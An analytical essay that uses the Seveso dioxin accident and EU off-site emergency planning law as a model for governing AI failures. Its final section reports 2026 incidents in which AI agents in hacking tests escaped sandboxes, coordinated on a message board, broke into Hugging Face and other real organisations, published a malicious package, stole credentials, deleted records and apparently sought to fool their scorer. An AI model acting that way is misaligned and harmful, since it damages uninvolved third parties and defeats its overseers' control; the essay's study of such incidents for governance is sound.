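# Off-site emergency planning and public warning duties as models for governing AI

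## The Seveso accident and the duties that reach beyond the site

Off-site emergency planning is how public authorities prepare to protect the people around a hazardous site if there is an accident. In the European Union it is based on the Seveso directives, a series of laws on major chemical hazards named after a town near Milan. In July 1976 a chemical factory beside the town released a cloud containing dioxin, and the authorities did not evacuate the first families until sixteen days later. The law that followed created three duties that extend beyond the site. Public authorities must write an emergency plan for the surrounding area, neighbouring sites must work out whether an accident at one could cause an accident at another, and residents must be told of the danger in advance.

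Similarly, a failure at a company that builds or runs a powerful AI system may harm people who have no dealings with the company and don't know what to do. The comparison is weak in one respect, because officials can map the area a chemical plant endangers, but an AI system may harm people anywhere.

### July 1976

The factory stood in Meda, next to Seveso, and made trichlorophenol, an ingredient of herbicides. It belonged to ICMESA, a subsidiary of the Swiss company Givaudan, itself owned by the drug maker Roche. At about 12:37 on a Saturday, a bursting disc, a plate that gives way under excess pressure, ruptured on a reactor, according to *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*, a case summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). A dense white cloud came out of a roof vent for about twenty minutes and drifted off the site, carrying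 a small amount of TCDD, a highly toxic dioxin.

Bruna De Marchi, Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz reconstructed the days after the accident in *A moral paradox*, published by United Nations University. On Sunday ICMESA's managers told the local authorities that a cloud of herbicide had escaped, asked them to warn the population, and sent samples to Switzerland. On Monday nearby residents were told not to eat vegetables from their gardens. By 14 July children had skin symptoms and small animals were dying. That day, by Roche's own account, Givaudan's technical director in Geneva told his counterpart at ICMESA that the samples contained TCDD.

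The company did not tell the authorities about the dioxin at first. On 15 July the mayor of Seveso declared about 12 hectares contaminated, home to some 200 people, and ordered warning signs and fences. The next day, when 13 children were in hospital, the company's managers showed officials maps of concentrations that the managers judged harmless to humans, and said they did not know what the substance was. The company told the authorities about the dioxin on 17 July according to Roche, and on 19 July according to others. The mayor learned of it on 20 July from a television journalist, who had heard it from a doctor at a research institute in Milan. The health officer confirmed it that evening, but the people at a town hall meeting that night were not told. "Ten days later they say it was dioxin," a resident complains in Science for the People's *Seveso*, a magazine article from the period.

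On 21 July Roche's director of clinical research recommended an evacuation, but the head of the regional health department was reluctant. The regional government held its first meeting with experts on 24 July and marked out a zone of about 15 hectares for evacuation. Two days later local authorities and soldiers evacuated 225 people. Officials kept enlarging the zone as new laboratory results came in, and by 29 July, 730 people had left an area of 108 hectares.

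There were two delays, with different causes. The company's silence accounts for most of the first. The second, between the public news of dioxin and the first evacuation, happened when the facts were largely known, but there was no agreement on who would decide, what measurement they would base the decision on, or where the evacuees would go. A law that only required the company to disclose what it knew would not have prevented the second delay.

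The harm turned out smaller than people feared that summer. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* puts the number of affected residents at about 37,000, including 736 in the most contaminated zone. HSE attributes no human deaths to the dioxin, though many people fell ill and thousands of animals died. Doctors counted 193 cases of chloracne, a skin disease that left some victims with permanent scars. A twenty-year follow-up, *Cancer incidence in the population exposed to dioxin after the "Seveso accident"*, found overall cancer incidence in line with expectations in all three contaminated zones. Officials knew none of this in July 1976, when they had to choose between moving people and waiting for more samples.

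### The directives of 1982, 1996 and 2012

A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own national law. The first on major accidents dates from 24 June 1982. According to the Institute for European Environmental Policy's *Manual of European Environmental Policy* (2012), the European Parliament had pressed for it after Seveso, and earlier accidents at Flixborough in England and Beek in the Netherlands had also shown that existing controls were inadequate. Amendments followed the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed at least 3,000 people, and the 1986 spill from a Sandoz plant into the Rhine. The European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996) then replaced the 1982 law. It made operators' safety reports public, allowed authorities to stop a site that had not submitted its reports, and brought in land-use planning. The current law, often called Seveso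 III, is the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), which member states have had to apply since June 2015. Its recitals, where the European Union gives its reasons, describe the older rules as broadly fit for purpose and the accident rate as stable. The changes were mostly meant to match a new system for classifying chemicals and to give the public better information.

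The directive's structure depends mostly on four terms. An *establishment* is the whole location under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present, including shared infrastructure. The *operator* is the person or company that runs or controls it. A *competent authority* is a public body that a member state appoints to carry out the directive, and a state may appoint several. An annex sets two threshold quantities for each substance or class of substance. A site above the lower one falls under the directive, and a site above the higher one is *upper-tier* and has heavier duties. Stocks of different substances can count together, so a site with 60 per cent of the threshold quantity of one toxic gas and 50 per cent of that of another is over the threshold. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives a total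 of 11,059 establishments in the EU in 2022, about 43 per cent of them upper-tier.

The directive's requirements all exist to deal with the *major accident*, which it defines as an occurrence, such as a major emission, fire or explosion, that results from uncontrolled developments in the operation of an establishment and leads to serious danger to human health or the environment. The danger may be immediate or delayed, inside the site or outside it, and the occurrence must involve a dangerous substance.

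The Seveso directive applies to hazards that stay in one place. It excludes the transport of dangerous substances by road, rail, water or air outside an establishment, as well as pipelines beyond the site. Chlorine in a tank at a plant is covered, for example, but other rules apply when it is carried by train. The directive also excludes military sites and radiation hazards.

### Planning for the failure of the other defences

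Safety specialists rank the defences against a major accident. Prevention comes first and keeps the reaction under control and the substance in its vessel. Mitigation reduces the impact once prevention has failed, for instance with a tank that catches what a vent releases. Emergency response deals with whatever gets past both. *Emergency Planning for Chemical Accident Hazards*, a 2016 guide for inspectors published by the Major Accident Hazards Bureau at the European Commission's research centre, recommends assigning response measures, on the site and off it, to every major accident scenario. It considers this good practice even for scenarios the operator believes are under control, since prevention and mitigation can always both fail.

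At Seveso, the plant's operation, its safeguards and the emergency response all failed. According to HSE, staff had interrupted the production cycle and left the mixture without stirring or cooling, and the reactor had no automatic control system. The bursting disc was set to guard against excess pressure in the compressed air that moved materials into the reactor. A disc with a lower setting would have vented earlier, at a less hazardous temperature. The factory also lacked the second vessel that the disc's manufacturer had recommended for recovering toxic material. The response failed because the company had no information to offer on the chemicals, and communication broke down between the company and the authorities and among the authorities.

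The Institute for European Environmental Policy cites a Commission review of 130 major accidents since 1982, which found that existing knowledge and proper management could have prevented 95 per cent of them. The review is the best evidence for spending the money on prevention, but it is also a fair argument for having an emergency plan, because the accidents happened even though that knowledge was available.

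Major accidents still happen. The European Commission lists 62 for 2019 to 2022, roughly one a year for every 700 establishments, and the list is incomplete because some investigations were still open. The Commission's text reports 39 deaths on the sites and one outside, but its chart adds up to only 24 in total. On either count, most of the dead were probably workers. We cannot tell from these figures whether off-site planning helped keep deaths outside the sites so low or whether most accidents never reached that far.

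### The three off-site duties

Article 12 of the 2012 directive requires the operator of every upper-tier establishment to write an internal emergency plan for the site and to give the authorities the information they need. The authorities must then write an external plan for the measures to take outside the site.

Article 9, on domino effects, requires the competent authority to identify establishments of either tier whose location, closeness to each other and stocks of dangerous substances could make a major accident more likely or worse. The authority must also ensure that their operators exchange information.

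Under Article 14, everyone likely to be affected by a major accident at an upper-tier establishment must regularly receive clear information on safety measures and how to behave, without having to ask for it.

De Marchi, Funtowicz and Ravetz use a thought experiment to ask whether these duties would have helped in 1976. They suppose that the factory had complied with the directive and the explosion had happened anyway. The public would probably have learned of the dioxin sooner, the evacuation would have been faster and exposure would have been lower. But they doubt that there would have been less dread, or less stigma for the town the accident was named after.

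They also raise an objection that applies to any such law. Roche promised on 11 August 1976 to cover the costs of the damage, and they think that compensating people early and openly accepting blame made the town's recovery possible. A company that had followed every rule might have fought the claims in court, on its lawyers' advice that compliance reduced its liability. Prior regulation could then leave victims worse off after an accident. The objection is serious, but it concerns liability law more than emergency plans. The directive sets up public authorities "without prejudice to the operator's responsibilities", so an authority's plan does not take over the operator's duty to prevent accidents and limit their consequences. It does not guarantee anyone quick compensation either.

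### What the "site" is for an AI system

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a *frontier developer* is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains these models. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's *weights*, until the model performs well. The weights are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, while others publish them for anyone to download.

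The chips are in data centres, which may belong to the developer or to a cloud company that rents them out, and one model can run in several countries at once. This makes the word "establishment" hard to apply, because the company that controls the model may not control the building, and the building's owner may know little about what runs inside it.

An *AI agent* is a model connected to software that lets it act. The model proposes a step, such as running a command or opening a web page, and the software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the task is finished. An agent with an internet connection and a set of passwords can do much of what a person at a keyboard can do, so developers test agents in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment that is supposed to keep their actions from affecting anything real.

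Off-site harm from a chemical plant comes from gas, heat, fragments or poisoned water leaving the site. With AI, an agent could cause off-site harm without any physical release by getting out of a sandbox and breaking into the computers of a company that had nothing to do with the test, perhaps on another continent. A thief could also copy the weights, which would move the hazard to one or more new sites that no authority knows about, and the developer could not call it back. Deliberate misuse by a customer fits the Seveso definition less well, because a major accident results from uncontrolled developments in the operator's own work, and a misused system may be running as the operator intended.

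The dioxin also thinned out as it travelled. Officials at Seveso could measure it in the soil and draw their zones from the readings. The worst zone had more than 50 micrograms per square metre, the next had 5 to 50, and the outermost had less than 5. Harm that spreads over a computer network does not weaken with distance, so a server ten thousand kilometres away can be as exposed as one in the next room. Much of Seveso law assumes a neighbourhood that can be mapped, most plainly in Article 9, which refers to geographical position and proximity. Other parts, such as the duty to give the authorities what they need for a plan, do not obviously need a map. Which of the three duties depend on a bounded neighbourhood, and which would still work without one?

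## The external emergency plan

A public authority writes the external emergency plan, which sets out what the emergency services, the council and residents should do in the area around an upper-tier site or a cluster of such sites. The plan settles in advance questions like those that delayed the evacuation of Seveso, such as who may order people to leave and where they will go.

The external plan overlaps with several other documents. The operator's *safety report* describes how the company manages safety, what surrounds the plant, which major accidents could happen there and what should prevent them. The operator's internal emergency plan is for its own staff, but European Union rules require it to name someone who deals with the authority in charge of the external plan. Most areas also have a general civil protection plan for how police, fire and ambulance services work together in any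 disaster. The external plan takes its accident scenarios from the safety report and much of its chain of command from the civil protection plan. It adds details specific to the site, such as which substance may escape and what people living nearby should do.

### What Article 12 requires

Planning starts with the operator, which must give the authority "the necessary information", a term that Article 12 of the European Union's 2012 directive does not define. For *Severnside External Emergency Plan for COMAH* (Parsons and Pillinger, 2025), which covers an industrial area near Bristol, the companies described the nature, extent and likely effects of a major accident at their sites. An operator must provide the information a reasonable time before opening a new site or making a modification that changes the stock of dangerous substances. If a site comes under the directive in some other way,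 the operator has two years.

The authority then has two years from receiving the information to write the plan. So a new plant can legally run for a year or more with no plan for its neighbours, and a site that newly falls under the directive can go without one for up to four years. The UK Government's *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015) give the local authority only six months, or up to nine if the regulator agrees in writing, which suggests that two years is generous.

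Member states choose who writes the plan. In Ireland, according to the Health and Safety Authority's *External emergency plans*, the duty falls on the local authority, the health service and the police. In the Netherlands it belongs to 25 "safety regions", which run the fire service and disaster response.

Under the directive, every plan must aim to limit damage by containing and controlling incidents, protect people and the environment from the effects of a major accident, get the necessary information to the public and to the services in the area, and provide for the clean-up afterwards.

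An annex to the European Union directive lists what a plan must contain. The list begins with the names or positions of the people who may start the emergency procedures and of those who take charge outside the site. The plan must also include arrangements for receiving early warning of an incident, calling out responders and coordinating their resources. It must provide for helping the operator on the site and for action off it, including responses to the accident scenarios in the safety report. Finally, it must include a way of telling the public what has happened and how to behave.

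An external plan depends heavily on which accident scenarios it covers. The operator normally defines the possible accidents in its safety report, but the Major Accident Hazards Bureau found at a 2012 meeting of inspectors in Dublin that countries differ on who chooses the ones that shape the external plan. Some countries plan for the worst credible case and ignore the operator's safety equipment when calculating the consequences. Others take into account equipment they consider reliable. The British Ministry of Defence's *DSA03.OME Part 4 (JSP 498)* (2020), which covers explosives sites, recommends concentrating on the most likely events without ignoring rare and severe ones, such as a toxic gas leak.

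The public must have an early opportunity to comment when an authority draws up a plan or changes it substantially. Dutch public consultation comes late by that standard. According to the Landelijk Expertisecentrum Industriële Veiligheid's *Beantwoording EU vragen rampbestrijdingsplannen* (2023), the Dutch answers to the European Commission's questions on emergency plans, a safety region's board adopts a new plan before the region puts it on display for six weeks. Objections can still lead to changes.

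Authorities must review and test each plan, and update it where necessary, at least every three years. The article does not define a test. Most tests are desktop exercises, in which officials talk through an accident, because these cost less and are easier to organise than live exercises with vehicles and people in the field. The inspectors in Dublin thought both kinds were necessary. Desktop exercises help officials understand each other's roles, while live ones are better at exposing weaknesses. When a test exposes a serious weakness, the authorities usually follow it up but do not repeat the test.

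Article 12(7) requires the operator, and the authority if necessary, to act on their plans without delay when a major accident occurs or when an uncontrolled event "could reasonably be expected" to lead to one. Officials therefore do not have to wait for proof of harm, as some did at Seveso.

Under Article 12(8), an authority may decide that a site needs no external plan, but it must base the decision on the safety report and give reasons. The article sets no test, but the usual ground is that no accident there could cause harm beyond the site boundary. In one Dutch case, the heat from the worst fire would have reached only an empty meadow. In Britain the local authority has to apply for the exemption, and HSE has a written procedure for granting or refusing it.

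### A toxic gas release near Bristol

Severnside, on the Severn estuary north-west of Bristol, has so many hazardous sites close together that two councils share one external plan for all of them. The councils publish the first part of the plan but keep the second, which contains the scenarios for each site, confidential. The leak in this example is therefore invented, but the response follows the published part.

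Suppose a storage tank at one of the sites starts to leak a toxic gas. The Cabinet Office's *Accidental large toxic chemical release from an onshore major hazard (COMAH) site*, part of the British government's register of national risks, describes a similar accident in which a large release near a town, possibly with no fire or explosion, kills and injures people and leaves some with health problems for more than five years.

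Staff notice the leak and start the internal plan. They must then decide whether they have an internal incident or an "External COMAH Emergency" (COMAH is Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations). It is external if the effects reach or may reach beyond the site boundary, or if the event is out of control and could get that far. The operator calls the emergency number and gives a standard message stating whether this is a major incident, the exact location, the type of accident, the hazards, the safest way in, the number of casualties and the services needed. If the operator is unsure whether the incident is major, the template's advice is "if in doubt go Yes".

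If the operator has not declared an external emergency, the fire commander at the scene may do so. An operator at Severnside who kept quiet, as ICMESA's managers did, therefore could not stop the external plan from starting once firefighters had arrived and seen the leak.

The fire service's control room alerts the police and the ambulance service, and the police alert the councils. Any agency can ask for a conference call, which should start no sooner than half an hour after the notification so that duty officers have time to get a briefing. Meanwhile, the public warning goes ahead separately. The site, or a police or fire commander at the scene, can ask for the area's sirens, but a senior police officer makes the final decision, on advice from the site. The sirens' batteries last between 25 and 45 minutes, so the planners suggest short bursts.

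The company can also ask Bristol City Council to text the other hazardous sites and everyone who has registered for the messages. The registered recipients include deaf tenants of a sheltered housing scheme, who would not hear a siren. The council's operator checks the caller's name, number and company against a list before sending the text.

Residents have already learned from a booklet to go in, stay in and tune in when the sirens sound. They should close the windows and doors, switch off ventilation and heating, put out any flames and listen to local radio. Parents should leave their children at school, where staff will look after them. The police have a media statement ready, with blanks for the time and the name of the site, and must issue it as soon as the sirens sound.

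Parsons and Pillinger treat shelter as the main protection in this kind of accident, since a closed building keeps out much of a passing cloud and a person on the road is exposed to it. They also insist that anyone who sounds the sirens should expect people to stay indoors. The siren is useful only because residents learned its single meaning beforehand, so it would be a bad way to order an evacuation.

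Sheltering is the wrong choice for some substances, and people may have to evacuate instead. Weather forecasters can use the wind to predict where the cloud will drift, and can give a fuller forecast once the chemical has been identified. The Environment Agency and the UK Health Security Agency can send teams to test the air in the community. The group that coordinates the response, which includes representatives of all the agencies, takes advice from the health agency or a panel of scientists and then decides whether to evacuate. The police run the evacuation. The council opens reception centres, which it chooses on the day by wind direction, size and availability. The councils and the health service have lists of people who may need help to leave.

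Everyone else waits indoors until the all-clear, a tone that rises, holds and then falls. Advice on when to stop the sirens also comes from the incident site. The sirens sound both signals as a test at 3pm on the third day of each month, so that residents can tell them apart. After the all-clear, the affected council leads the recovery. Its staff and the other agencies map the contamination, check food and water, and choose a cleanup method, which can range from letting the substance weather away to digging out the topsoil.

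The plan would have settled two of the arguments that delayed the evacuation at Seveso in 1976, because it specifies who decides and who finds somewhere for people to go. It does not set a gas concentration for evacuation, but leaves that to the health agency's advice and the group's judgement. Unlike at Seveso, people are already indoors while the experts decide.

A plan like this needs frequent updates. The council issued six versions between October 2021 and June 2025 because one site moved into the upper tier, another was no longer covered by the regulations, and the list of who alerts whom changed.

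### How many sites have a tested plan

Member states report to the European Commission every few years on how they carry out the directive. The figures below come from the Commission's *Report on the application in the Member States of Directive 96/82/EC* (2017), its report on 2015 to 2018, and its *On the Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025).

| Period | Upper-tier sites with neither a plan nor an exemption | Plans tested within the required interval |
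|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | not given | 60% |
| 2009–2011 | 7% | 73% |
| 2012–2014 | 8% | 75% |
| 2015–2018 | 5% | 77% |
| 2019–2022 | 4% | 79% |

Most sites have a plan, but about a fifth of the plans, roughly 900, had gone more than three years without a test. The EU had about 4,750 upper-tier sites in 2022, so the last row represents nearly 200 sites with neither a plan nor permission to do without one, though some of these may be reporting mistakes.

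The trends are less certain than they look in the table. In its report on 2015 to 2018, the European Commission compares the 5 per cent of sites without a plan with 12 per cent in the previous period. The 12 per cent seems to include 187 sites that authorities had formally exempted, while the 5 per cent leaves exempted sites out. Excluding exempted sites from both figures, the share fell from 8 per cent to 5 per cent.

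The European Commission says testing dropped in 2019 to 2022, which seems to conflict with a rise from 77 to 79 per cent. The United Kingdom left the EU in between, so the two figures cover different sets of countries, and the small difference probably doesn't show whether testing rose or fell.

Testing also varies widely between countries. Most states reported in 2018 that they had tested all their plans, but a few had very high failure rates. One state told the European Commission that tests were hard to organise because its emergency services were mostly volunteers. Another had a single plan for the whole country that was not specific to any site, and it was not clear how anyone tested it. That state has since replaced it with individual plans. For the most recent period, the most common explanation for missed tests was the COVID-19 pandemic, followed by shortages of staff and money, and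 missing information for the plans. Tests can be expensive, and in a number of countries the authorities pay the whole cost, while in others the operator pays some of it.

Even the Netherlands, a rich country with a long history of chemical industry, lacks some of the external emergency plans it should have. The Landelijk Expertisecentrum Industriële Veiligheid counted about 265 sites that should have a plan, and 27 that had none in 2019 to 2022. The safety regions had decided that seven sites did not need one, which left at least 20, over 7 per cent, with neither a plan nor a decision that none was needed. Most of the explanations were that the possible accident was too small to need a special plan, but one region's work had stopped during the pandemic, and elsewhere there were too few people to write plans. Many of the plans that did pass a test were generic ones built around a few basic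 scenarios.

These figures show that plans exist and have been practised, but they show much less about whether the plans would work. The inspectors at the Dublin workshop agreed that an inspector generally cannot judge whether each measure in a plan is adequate, and can only look for signs that competent people thought about it and tested it. An external plan does not prevent accidents, so its absence would show up in how many people an accident hurts. The Commission's reassurance in 2017 that there was no evidence of more major accidents in the states that lagged behind is therefore beside the point. There are few cases to learn from, since states reported no deaths outside a site between 2005 and 2014.

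### West, Texas

An explosion in the United States shows more clearly what can happen without a plan. On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire started at the West Fertilizer Company, which stored and sold fertiliser in the small town of West, Texas. The explosion came 20 minutes later, according to the trade publication Safety News Alert. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported that about thirty tons of ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, had heated up in the fire and exploded (*Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report*, 2016).

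The explosion at the West Fertilizer Company killed fifteen people and injured more than 260. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) reports that twelve of the dead were emergency responders and three were members of the public. The blast also damaged schools, a nursing home and a block of flats.

The firefighters did not know that the fertiliser could explode, according to a report on the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's findings by AIHA (2016), an American association for occupational health specialists. Other fire departments had faced the same hazard, but the lessons from those fires had not reached the towns where companies stored the material. West's volunteer fire department had no duty to plan for an ammonium nitrate emergency and had not trained its members for chemical fires, according to the trade magazine BIC Magazine. Residents did not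 know of the danger either, although the United States has had a right-to-know law on chemical hazards since 1986. The Board also lists the lack of an established command system at the scene among the reasons for the responders' deaths, and it found the technical guidance on ammonium nitrate limited and conflicting.

Twenty minutes is too short to identify a chemical, find out how it behaves in a fire, and work out how far back to stand, so someone has to do this beforehand. At Severnside, the emergency services and the operator have agreed in advance on a "fire wallet" that the first fire commander receives on arrival, with maps of the site's flammable and toxic materials and its hydrants. A similar packet at West, with a warning to keep away from a large fire near the ammonium nitrate and clear the surrounding streets, would probably have saved most of the twelve responders. The U.S. Chemical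 Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* makes a comparable recommendation, that West's fire department write procedures for planning ahead at sites with hazardous materials.

The case is a limited argument for the European system, which might have missed West too. The Seveso directive's upper-tier threshold for ammonium nitrate fertiliser of normal commercial quality is 5,000 tonnes, so a European warehouse with only the thirty tons that exploded would not have needed an external plan. Planning was also only one of several failures. The Board blamed weak regulation and how close the plant was to its neighbours, and both problems are common. The Texas Tribune (2016) reported the Board's finding that 83 per cent of the 40 similar sites in Texas were within a quarter of a mile of a home. The Board has no power to enforce its recommendations.

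### What a working plan needs

A plan like the Severnside one depends on five conditions, which also apply to plans for any other hazard, including the AI failures that governments have begun to plan for.

1. Someone knows the hazard, and that knowledge has reached the people who will respond. At West, specialists knew what ammonium nitrate could do and the firefighters did not. Inspectors in Europe are therefore advised to ask whether the control room and the emergency teams understand what the plant could do, and not just whether the company does.

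2. The authority has scenarios that are detailed enough to prepare for. It needs to know how an accident would start, how it could get worse and roughly whom it would affect. If an accident is of a kind that nobody foresaw, the responders can fall back only on general civil protection arrangements.

3. A responsible authority has the power to act outside the site. It has to have the legal right to give orders there, a named person who can use it at any hour, and enough staff. The Dutch regions that lacked people to write their plans had the legal responsibility without the means.

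4. There is time to act between the alarm and the harm. The Major Accident Hazards Bureau suggests that inspectors ask, for each scenario, whether the operator has estimated how long it would take from the first sign of trouble to a major escalation. If the answer is shorter than the time needed to raise the alarm and reach a decision, the authority can only prepare for the aftermath.

5. There is a protective action that helps, and the people in danger can carry it out themselves. Closing the windows against a gas cloud is cheap and quick, and anyone who can reach a building can do it. Without something comparable to recommend, a siren would only tell people that they were in danger.

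## The AI test breaches disclosed in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The tests measure how well a model can hack, so the developers switch off some safeguards and rely on a sandbox to contain the agents. Nobody had told the agents to attack these organisations. A *control incident* is an event in which AI agents take significant actions nobody told them to take and breach limits set by their operator. The harm was off-site because the affected organisations had no part in the tests.

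### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The test at OpenAI was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most of what outsiders know about the company's response comes from a 37-page technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

The earliest signs came during training, when agents started to leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. Around then an OpenAI team noticed an agent using this message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI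 does not give their reasons.

The agents kept the server so busy that it failed late on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, and on 6 July they told the software's maker about the flaw. Tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, incident response leaders did not know about the message board or see why it mattered at the time, although the staff who handled the June alert had seen it. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

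The restart looks like the more serious mistake. On 27 June the responders had evidence of odd behaviour inside OpenAI's own network. By 5 July they knew that agents had taken over a shared server, but they fixed the flaws they had found without working out what the agents had been doing on it.

The agents next attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of the units that process its datasets, and copied four private code repositories. They went from one such unit to administrator-level access on several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, and most of this happened over a weekend.

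Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. It told the public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company knew that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the attack, but not which model powered the system or who was running it. It had informed law enforcement and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. As a precaution, it advised users to replace their access tokens, the strings of characters that let software log in to an account, and to review their recent activity. The first public warning came from the victim and included a protective action users could take themselves.

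Hugging Face also closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a blog post on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, dates the contact to 16 July.

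On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems, where agents had again gained administrator access. Responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later. Early on 20 July they disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. That day they also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company so it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their own evidence. The two companies now had good reason to think they were investigating the same attack.

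OpenAI had not detected the attack on Hugging Face. The alert of 19 July concerned other activity, which according to OpenAI played no part in the attack. Without that alert, OpenAI might not have recognised the attack until Hugging Face's investigators followed up the server name.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models were responsible. The August report shows a much longer gap of 23 days from the June alert, or nearly eight weeks from the signs in late May. In it, OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response."

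On 27 July Hugging Face published a long technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The next day OpenAI added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's 23 pages with OpenAI's short update. OpenAI's July statements did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July.

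OpenAI's clean-up also took at least six days. The company shut down the related family of internal models by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the main one on 25 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

### Anthropic's review

Anthropic found its incidents by searching the records of its own hacking tests. It began the search on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all such tests that day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff examined 141,006 runs and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. In each, a version of its model Claude had broken into a real organisation. On Monday 27 July the company notified the three organisations and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing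 until Anthropic told them. When the company published its account on 30 July, it was still trying to reach the third.

In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

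The remaining incident affected people nobody had targeted. Claude uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude's code stole credentials from that system, and Claude used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

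The first review missed some tests with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering records for an outside investigation, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic disclosed it in September, after scanning roughly 481 million records and finding nothing else as severe. Anthropic said it had by then notified all affected parties. It also disclosed that in the attack on the company with the shared name, Claude had deleted records as well as copied user data.

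### Causes and outside reviews

OpenAI attributes its incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. But OpenAI also found that cheating had increased during the main model's training, and that training had sometimes rewarded it, which makes the incident look less like a rare accident.

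The company invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the answers to their tasks, but the reviewers concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The reviewers warn that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, because there was so much material.

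Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that the reviewers looked only at 7 to 13 July. Their review period formally began on 26 June, but METR confirms that nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three reviewers, explains in a summary that the safeguards, the extent of the breach and OpenAI's own response were out of scope. So the review, the most detailed outside study of the incident, does not assess the decision of 27 June or the restart of 7 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, though METR says it removed nothing else important without the reviewers noting it. The reviewers took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. They admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced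 some of their drafting choices.

In July Anthropic blamed the breaches mainly on the set-up of the tests. A misunderstanding with Irregular had left the internet connection open although Claude had been told there was none, so Claude took real systems for part of the exercise. By September Anthropic had concluded that its models had also been reckless and had reasoned with a bias towards carrying on. When its staff replayed the PyPI incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Claude mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's records and to employees who may share confidential information.

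Anthropic attributes the errors in its July account partly to its wish to disclose quickly. Disclosing quickly was probably right, because an organisation whose credentials have been stolen needs to change them whether or not the developer understands why its model stole them. Anthropic could correct its explanation later. The authorities at Seveso, by contrast, waited for better information.

### The timelines beside an external plan

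| Step | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First sign inside the developer | Late May, then alerts on 27 June and 5 July | None before the review of 23 July |
| First break-in outside | 9 July at a cloud company's customer, 11 July at Hugging Face | January; April for the incidents disclosed in July |
| Developer recognises its own role | 20 July | 24 July |
| Notice to those affected | 20 July to Hugging Face, others later | 27 July, with one organisation not yet reached |
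| Notice to the public | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July, and September for the fourth incident |

Most of the delay came before the companies recognised what had happened. After that, both disclosed it faster than the factory's owners at Seveso had. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to tell the organisations and six to tell the public.

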